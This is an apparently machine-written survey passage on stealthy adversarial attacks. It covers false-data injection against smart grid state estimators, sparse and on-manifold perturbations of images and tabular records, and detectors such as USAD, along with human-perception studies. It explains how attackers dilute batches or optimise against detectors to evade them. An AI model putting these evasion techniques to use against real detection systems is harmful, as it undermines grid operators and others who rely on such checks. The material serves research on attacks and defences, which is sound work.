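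*An information theoretic vulnerability metric for data integrity attacks on smart grids* (2022) cites the Chernoff–Stein lemma to link KL divergence to detection. In one form of the lemma, an operator who must catch a fixed share of attacks and observes T independent sets of readings can reduce the false alarm rate to about e^(−T·D), where D is the KL divergence.

In this example, all distributions are Gaussian and a single reading has a variance of 1, of which 0.9 comes from the state and 0.1 from sensor noise. An attacker who adds independent noise of variance v causes a KL divergence of (v − log(1 + v))/2. The last column gives rough estimates based on the lemma.

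| Added variance | Information about the state | KL divergence | Observations for 1 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.0023 | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.153 | about 30 |

The small change removes about a quarter of the information and is very hard to detect. The large one removes about three quarters, but its KL divergence is 65 times as high. For small v, the divergence grows with v², while the loss of information grows roughly in proportion to v, so an attacker can remove a little information with almost no added risk of detection.

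An attacker with access to every sensor does best with random changes that vary along the same directions as the noiseless readings. These changes lie in the column space of H, so the attack is tangent, but it alters every reading. Ye and colleagues then limited the number of sensors the attacker could access. On grids of 9 and 14 buses, attackers with fewer sensors removed less information, and they conclude that an attacker who stays stealthy with few sensors necessarily causes less disruption.

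Coordinated changes, which varied together, removed more information than independent changes to the same number of sensors and were less likely to trigger the alarm. As the number of attacked sensors grew, the gap between the coordinated attack and an attack on all sensors shrank exponentially, while the gap for the independent attack hardly changed. The geometry may explain this. In the four-reading example, the first two readings have to change by the same amount to stay on the surface, and independent random changes are almost never equal.

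When the changes are independent, altering more sensors can make an attack easier to detect. Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints*, found on a 30-bus grid that the information fell steadily with each altered reading, but the probability of detection jumped once the number of altered readings passed a critical value. Raising λ from 2 to 30 made small attacks harder to detect but did not change that critical value, which suggests that it depends on the layout of the grid.

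### Large changes

An undetectable change can be as large as the attacker likes in the linear model, but not on a real grid, because the flow along a real line depends on the sine of the angle difference between its ends. Suppose the difference is 0.3 radians and the attacker plans a shift of 0.1 with the linear model, using the correct slope at that point. The planned flow is then wrong by 0.0016, in units where the largest possible flow is 1. For a shift of 0.2, the error is 0.0072. Sensor noise of 0.5 per cent, about 0.002 here, could hide the smaller error but probably not the larger one.

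Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinearity partly protects the grid against changes designed with a linear model. Their attacks still worked in simulations that used the nonlinear equations, but the changes added up to at most 8 per cent of the total size of the readings. Defenders can't rely on this protection against someone who knows the full equations, because the readings of any other possible state are also consistent with each other. Such a change can also be sparse, because shifting all the angles in one part of the grid equally leaves the differences within that part, and therefore their sines, unchanged.

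## Which perturbations do detectors and people notice?

An attacker who knows a power grid's measurement matrix H can prove in advance that the residual test will miss a change. Such a proof isn't possible for photographs or credit records because nobody knows their manifold, so the only way to find out which perturbations go unnoticed is to test perturbed examples on detectors and people.

For sparse attacks on images, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, built a detector that judges one image at a time. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, judged images in batches and tested both sparse and dense attacks. For attacks along the manifold, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, used an autoencoder to alter records in tables and counted how many of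 the altered records were statistical outliers. The table gives some results from these papers, with rates in per cent. Adult is a data set of census records.

| Attack | Detector | What it judges | Attacker used the detector | False alarms | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack, CIFAR-10 | Zuo and colleagues | single images | no | 2.0 | 98.4 |
| JSMA, CIFAR-10 | Zuo and colleagues | single images | no | 2.0 | 99.5 |
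| Sparse-PGD, 10 to 100 pixels, CIFAR-10 | USAD | batches | no | 5 | 100 in nearly all settings |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | USAD | batches of 10 | no | 5 | 100 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | USAD | batches of 10 | yes | 5 | 81.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, CIFAR-10 | USAD | batches of 50 | yes | 5 | 44.8 |
| PGD, Adult | outlier test of He and colleagues | single records | no | 5 intended | 78.2 |
| Latent-space attack, Adult | outlier test of He and colleagues | single records | in part | 5 intended | 16.5 |

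The last column doesn't rank the attacks, because the rows differ in so much else.

### One input or a whole batch

Adversarial inputs are much easier to detect in a batch than one at a time. For example, a detector that flags 20 per cent of adversarial inputs and 5 per cent of clean ones misses four attacks out of five when used on single inputs. A defender could instead collect 50 inputs and raise an alarm when the detector flags six or more. If the inputs are independent, a clean batch sets off the alarm 3.8 per cent of the time, and a batch of 50 adversarial inputs does so 95 per cent of the time. If only five of the 50 are adversarial, the alarm goes off only 10 per cent of the time.

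USAD compares the batch as a whole with a reference set of clean inputs, instead of counting flags.

1. Pass both sets through the classifier and record each input's features from the last hidden layer.
2. Measure how widely the features spread in each set.
3. Add random noise to each input 200 times and measure how its features vary in response. Adversarial inputs often lie near a decision boundary, so their features should be less stable.
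4. Combine the two sets' differences in spread and in response to noise into one score.
5. Pool the sets, split the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the score. Repeat this many times, and raise an alarm if the real score is higher than 95 per cent of the random ones.

The last step keeps false alarms at or below 5 per cent if clean inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set. The spread in step 2 is 1 minus the average similarity between two members of a set, where the similarity of features φ and φ′ is exp(−‖φ − φ′‖²/2σ²). If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.7 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.3. The test uses the squared difference, 0.01, which grows whether the attack scatters the features or bunches them together.

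An attacker can weaken the test by mixing adversarial inputs with clean ones. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect using PGD at ε = 8/255 and 100 reference images. The table gives the percentage of batches that the test flagged.

| Adversarial share of the batch | Batch of 100 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 83.9 | 92.8 | 96.1 |
| 5 per cent | 27.3 | 36.6 | 39.6 |
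| 2 per cent | 11.1 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| 1 per cent | 8.9 | 6.1 | 6.7 |

When only a small share of the batch is adversarial, larger batches help little because the reference set stays the same size. With n reference inputs and m inputs in the batch, the precision of the comparison depends on nm/(n + m). For n = 100, this is 50 when m = 100 and 91 when m = 1,000, and it never exceeds 100. If the adversarial share halves, nm/(n + m) must be about four times as large to keep the same detection rate. The test therefore rarely detects an attacker who sends one adversarial image in a hundred, even with ordinary PGD, so restricting the perturbation could do little more to help the attacker avoid detection.

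Both measures also flag harmless changes in the data. On clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes, the spread measure falsely flagged 9.75 per cent of batches and the noise measure 7.77 per cent. With thresholds set to flag only 1 per cent of these batches, each measure still detected more than 99 per cent of undiluted PGD batches.

### Why a few large changes stand out

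Zuo and colleagues argue that l0 attacks' tendency to make a few large changes is an inherent weakness, because the altered pixels are usually scattered and look like isolated specks. Their detector tries to repair these specks, then compares the image before and after the repair.

1. In each colour channel, mark values that are very low or very high, for example below 0.2 or above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignore a high value if the pixel's other two colour values are both above 0.7, because such a pixel is probably part of the sky or another bright area.
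2. Remove the marks from any connected region above a set size, since altered pixels seldom cluster.
3. Replace each value that is still marked with an estimate from its surroundings, a technique called inpainting.
4. Feed the original and repaired images to a Siamese network, which consists of two copies of one network with the same weights. Training brings the two outputs close together for clean images and pushes them apart for adversarial ones.

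In one example, an attack changes a pixel's red, green and blue values from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). The blue value is now above 0.8 while the other two are below 0.7, so the procedure marks it and fills it in from its neighbours.

The repair alone often undoes the attack. With the best settings for each attack on CIFAR-10, it restored the correct label for 87.3 per cent of successful examples from Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack and 96.1 per cent of those from JSMA. Accuracy fell to 95.6 per cent on clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

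The Siamese network works even when the repair is poor. Zuo and colleagues replaced inpainting with a reduction in the number of brightness levels, which leaves most of the specks in place, and the detection rate was still 99.6 per cent. An earlier detector that used the same reduction, but compared the classifier's outputs with a simple threshold, had caught 4.1 per cent. The Siamese network trained on 10,000 adversarial images and probably learned to recognise the specks themselves. A network trained only on JSMA detected 99.4 per cent of Carlini and Wagner's examples, and one trained only on theirs detected 98.7 per cent of JSMA's, which suggests that the network relies on something the two attacks share, such as large isolated changes, rather than on quirks of one attack.

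This weakness is inherent only in attacks that minimise the number of changed pixels and ignore everything else. Zhu and colleagues' homotopy attack changes no colour value by more than 0.05, so it could raise the blue value in the example from 0.62 to at most 0.67, which step 1 would not mark. An attack that groups its changes into patches could exceed the size limit in step 2. Such evasion requires changing more pixels, as Heshmati and colleagues found when they penalised large changes. A Siamese network might learn to detect these attacks too, but Zuo and colleagues trained and tested theirs on JSMA and on Carlini and Wagner's attack. They report that it also resisted an attack designed to bypass it.

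### Sparse attacks against a batch test

USAD also detects sparse attacks, even though it doesn't look for unusual pixels. Zhou and colleagues ran Sparse-PGD on CIFAR-10 with 10, 20, 50 or 100 changed pixels. Both USAD and its spread measure used alone flagged every adversarial batch in nearly all settings (a detection power of 1.000). Detection dropped slightly only at the smallest budget of an attack that limited the l1 norm.

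The likely reason is that USAD works on the classifier's features. A perturbation has to change these features to change the label, and at that layer it may make little difference whether the attacker altered ten pixels or a thousand.

USAD also flagged every batch from ordinary PGD at ε = 4/255, even with only ten images per batch, so these results don't show that sparse attacks are easier to detect than others. Smaller or more diluted batches of sparse examples would give a more useful comparison. Detection was less complete on video. Zhou and colleagues attacked 65 videos with a sparse attack and compared clips of 40 frames. They detected 81.5 per cent of the successful attacks, with no false alarms on clean clips.

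None of these sparse attacks was designed to evade the detector. Dense attacks designed to do so had very different results. With batches of ten, PGD optimised against the spread measure cut its detection rate from 100 to 18.6 per cent. PGD optimised against the full test cut detection only to 81.8 per cent, and detection stayed at 100 per cent with batches of 30 or more. But an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack reduced USAD's detection rate to 44.8 per cent with batches of 50. The same kind of attack completely evaded PFD, a recent detector that tests images one at a time. It is unknown whether a sparse attack could do as well against USAD, since it would have fewer pixels to change in order to both fool the classifier and evade the detector.

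### Hiding a record among other records

Tables of records often mix numbers with categories, which causes a problem for attacks that limit the l2 norm of the perturbation. Categories are commonly encoded as lists with a single 1, so switching from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) is a change of √2, about 1.41, however similar the two categories are. The attack therefore either leaves categories unchanged or needs a limit large enough to let it distort the numbers too.

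He and colleagues avoid this with a mixed-input variational autoencoder. It turns each category into a short list of learned numbers, combines these with the numerical features, and compresses everything into a code of 8 or 16 numbers. The decoder returns numerical values and the most probable category for each categorical feature. During training, an additional classifier predicts the label from the code, which helps to keep the classes apart. The attack encodes a record as z and searches for a change δ that minimises

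λ · max(true class score − best other score, 0) + ‖δ‖²,

where the scores come from the target model's classification of the decoded record.

To judge stealth, they measure how far the new code c = z + δ lies from the average code μ of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance,

√((c − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c − μ)),

uses the covariance matrix Σ of the training codes to count a step as longer in directions where codes vary less. A record is an outlier if this distance exceeds a cut-off. The In-Distribution Success Rate (IDSR) is then

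IDSR = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

The study covers six data sets and three types of model: an ordinary neural network (a multilayer perceptron), a soft decision tree and a transformer for tabular data. The table gives the ordinary network's results as percentages.

| Data set | Success, PGD | Success, latent | Outliers, PGD | Outliers, latent | IDSR, PGD | IDSR, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
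| Adult (income) | 95.8 | 51.0 | 78.2 | 16.5 | 20.8 | 42.6 |
| Phishing (websites) | 96.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| German (credit risk) | 89.5 | 9.4 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 9.4 |
| Electricity (prices) | 62.6 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 62.6 | 77.8 |
| PenDigits (pen strokes) | 85.4 | 90.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Covertype (forests) | 95.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 36.1 | 0.0 | 56.7 |

The latent attack had a higher IDSR than PGD in 14 of the 18 combinations of data set and model. On the other two models, its IDSR ranged from 11.1 per cent on German to 89.0 per cent on PenDigits. PGD had the lower outlier rate with every model on Electricity and PenDigits, although He and colleagues claim that latent attacks have lower rates on all data sets. PGD had a generous limit of 0.5 per feature, which they describe as half of each feature's range. A tighter limit would probably produce fewer outliers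 and fewer successes, so a fairer comparison would give the attacks the same outlier rate or the same success rate.

A record can lie on the learned surface and still fail the outlier test. When He and colleagues ran PGD on the codes, every resulting record came from the decoder and so lay on the surface. On Adult, however, 79.4 per cent were outliers for the ordinary network, because PGD had moved them to parts of the surface where training records are rare.

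The latent attack also depends on how well the autoencoder reproduces records. On the German dataset, which has only 1,000 records, the autoencoder returned the right category 74 per cent of the time, so about three of each record's 11 categorical features were wrong before the attack began. The attack succeeded on at most 13.4 per cent of these records. None of the altered records was an outlier for the ordinary network, but a loan applicant could make little use of a typical-looking record that no longer describes them.

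He et al. also tried to make the latent attack sparse. Without any penalty, the attack changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 features on the Adult dataset.

- A smooth substitute for the l0 norm had almost no effect. At different weights, the average ranged from 4.65 to 4.88 features.
- An l1 penalty reduced the total change from 4.45 to 2.55, but the attack still changed 4.55 features, and its success rate fell from 51 to 29 per cent.
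- Undoing unnecessary changes after the attack reduced the count in only one combination of data set and model.

He et al. suggest that the autoencoder already keeps changes sparse. It may instead set a minimum number of changes, because Adult has four numerical features and a decoder almost never reproduces a number exactly. A sparsity penalty could then hardly bring the count below four. But if those changes were only reconstruction errors, undoing them afterwards should have been easy, and it seldom worked. This suggests that the attack needed to change several features together, as the counting argument for tangent directions predicts.

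### When success and stealth disagree

An attack with a higher raw success rate can have a lower in-distribution success rate (IDSR). Suppose attack A fools the model on 80 of 100 records and attack B on 50, and 80 per cent of A's records are outliers, compared with 20 per cent of B's. A's IDSR is then 80 × 0.2 = 16 per cent, and B's is 50 × 0.8 = 40 per cent. An attacker should therefore prefer A when there is no detector but B when this outlier test is in use. The ranking of PGD and the latent attack reverses in the same way on the Adult and Covertype datasets.

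Multiplying the success rate by the share of records that are not outliers assumes that outliers are equally common among successful and failed attacks. If 50 of 100 attacks succeed and 50 records are outliers, the IDSR is 25 per cent. But the number of attacks that succeed without producing an outlier could be anywhere from 0, if the successful records are exactly the outliers, to 50, if the failed records are. Successful attacks may well need larger changes, in which case IDSR overstates how many go unnoticed. Malinin and Gales' joint success rate avoids this problem by counting the records that meet both conditions.

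The ranking on Adult holds despite this objection. PGD succeeded on 95.8 per cent of records and 78.2 per cent were outliers, so it must have both succeeded and passed the outlier test on between 17.6 and 21.8 per cent. The same calculation gives between 34.5 and 51.0 per cent for the latent attack.

### Testing an attack against its own manifold

A more serious problem is that He and colleagues use the same autoencoder to make the adversarial records and to judge them. The attack keeps δ small, so the new code stays close to the original record's code. This helps the attack pass the outlier test, which checks that the new code is not too unusual. The formula also uses the code that the attacker chose, but a defender would receive only the decoded record and have to encode it again, which might give a different code.

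Suppose the real data lie on a circle of radius 10.5, but the attacker's autoencoder has learned a circle of radius 10 and produces only records on that circle. A detector that measures distance from the attacker's circle gives these adversarial records a score of 0 and real records a score of 0.5, so the adversarial records look more normal than the real ones. A detector that has learned the correct circle gives real records 0 and adversarial records 0.5, so it can separate the two perfectly.

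Such a test can also be unfair to attacks that leave the surface, or too lenient on them. An encoder assigns a code to any record, and if the encoder is linear, the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the surface may not change the code. On PenDigits, the encoder reduces 16 features to 8 numbers, so PGD's outlier rate of 0.5 per cent could mean that its records were typical, or that the code omitted what was unusual about them. On Electricity, the code has as many numbers as the record has features, so the autoencoder may not define a lower-dimensional surface.

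The false alarm rate is uncertain too. If 16-number codes follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of them have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 26.3, the usual chi-square cut-off. The printed formula compares the unsquared distance with 26.3 instead of 5.1, which would flag almost no clean records rather than the intended 5 per cent. If the software does the same, a low outlier rate is weak evidence of stealth. Running the test on unaltered records would show the actual false alarm rate.

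To avoid the circularity, researchers can train the detector on different data and with a different kind of model from the attacker's. They should set its threshold on clean records that were not used to build either the attack or the detector, and give it only the finished adversarial records. They should also test it on records that the attacker's autoencoder has encoded and decoded without adversarial changes. If it flags these as often as the adversarial ones, it is detecting the autoencoder rather than the attack. Researchers can also use a consistency check that doesn't depend on a learned manifold, such as recalculating a debt-to-income ratio.

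### What people notice

Many claims that a perturbation is invisible, such as Croce and Hein's, rest on the researchers' own inspection or on automatic measures of image quality. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks with 346 people recruited online. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and identify the edited image in at least five of six pairs.

Each participant then rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images from one attack on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks. Participants rated each image separately and might never see the original of an altered one, so the study measured whether an image passes as real rather than whether people can find the change by comparison.

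Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours it with a colourisation model, and Natural Color Fool gives each region colours that are realistic for that kind of object. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models.

Even real photographs don't get the top rating when people are looking for signs of editing; they averaged 0.92 in the SemanticAdv experiment. Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible if the average rating of its images is within 0.2 of the average for real ones, which here means between 0.72 and 1.12. An attack has to pass two tests, one to rule out that its images score more than 0.2 lower on average and one to rule out that they score more than 0.2 higher. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, since a small study can easily miss a large difference.

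None of the six attacks was imperceptible by this standard. This is perhaps unsurprising for the colour-based attacks, which make large changes and rely on people accepting them. The result for diffusion models matters more for on-manifold attacks, whose appeal is that a good generator should produce only natural-looking images. ACA even limits how far the image's latent code can move. Evidently, an image can come from a generator of realistic photographs and still look altered to people.

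The test conditions may have made the attacks easier to notice than they would be in practice. The target was a classifier hardened against small l-infinity perturbations, so the attacks probably had to make larger changes than they would need to fool an ordinary classifier. The participants also knew to look for modifications, and the screening removed people who missed crude ones. Of 128 people invited to the SemanticAdv experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comparison of image pairs and 5 failed the attention checks. The results therefore apply better to attentive viewers, such as content moderators, than to people scrolling past a photograph.

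Automatic screening may not fully replace people. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, consistently flagged the adversarial images from only four of the six attacks. The study also doesn't include sparse attacks, so it can't show whether people notice a few altered pixels more easily than an image from a diffusion model.

### A test that could rank the restrictions

To find out which restriction hides best, researchers would have to run all the attacks against the same classifier, detectors and viewers.

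1. Attack the same images with ordinary PGD, tangent PGD, a latent-space search, latent chords, an l0 attack and an l0 attack with a cap on each change. For each attack, find the smallest budget that fools the classifier on 90 per cent of images. Some restricted attacks will never reach this level, so repeat the comparison at lower levels.
2. Train the attackers' generative models on one half of the data and the detectors on the other.
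3. Use detectors that rely on different evidence, such as reconstruction error, feature density, isolated pixels and the spread of a batch. Set each threshold so that the detector flags 1 per cent of unused clean inputs. With 10,000 clean images, the standard error of this rate is about 0.1 percentage points.
4. For single-input detectors, count the images that both fool the classifier and escape detection. For batch tests, find the smallest share of adversarial images at which the test catches half of the batches.
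5. Let each attacker optimise against one of the detectors while keeping to their restriction, then test the results on all the others. Include an attacker with no restriction except the size limit.
6. Have people label the images, to exclude any whose true label has changed, and rate them as in SCOOTER. At about 60 participants per attack, six attacks would need about 360 people.

If tangent or latent attacks evaded only the detector based on reconstruction error, their stealth would be specific to that kind of test. If they also evaded detectors that use other evidence, at the same success rate as the other attacks, this would support the idea that staying on the manifold makes attacks harder to detect in general. Comparison with the unrestricted attacker in step 5 shows how much either restriction adds once the attacker knows one of the detectors. If that attacker evaded the unseen detectors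 as often as the tangent or latent attacks did, knowing any one detector would help an attacker avoid detection as much as having a good model of the manifold.
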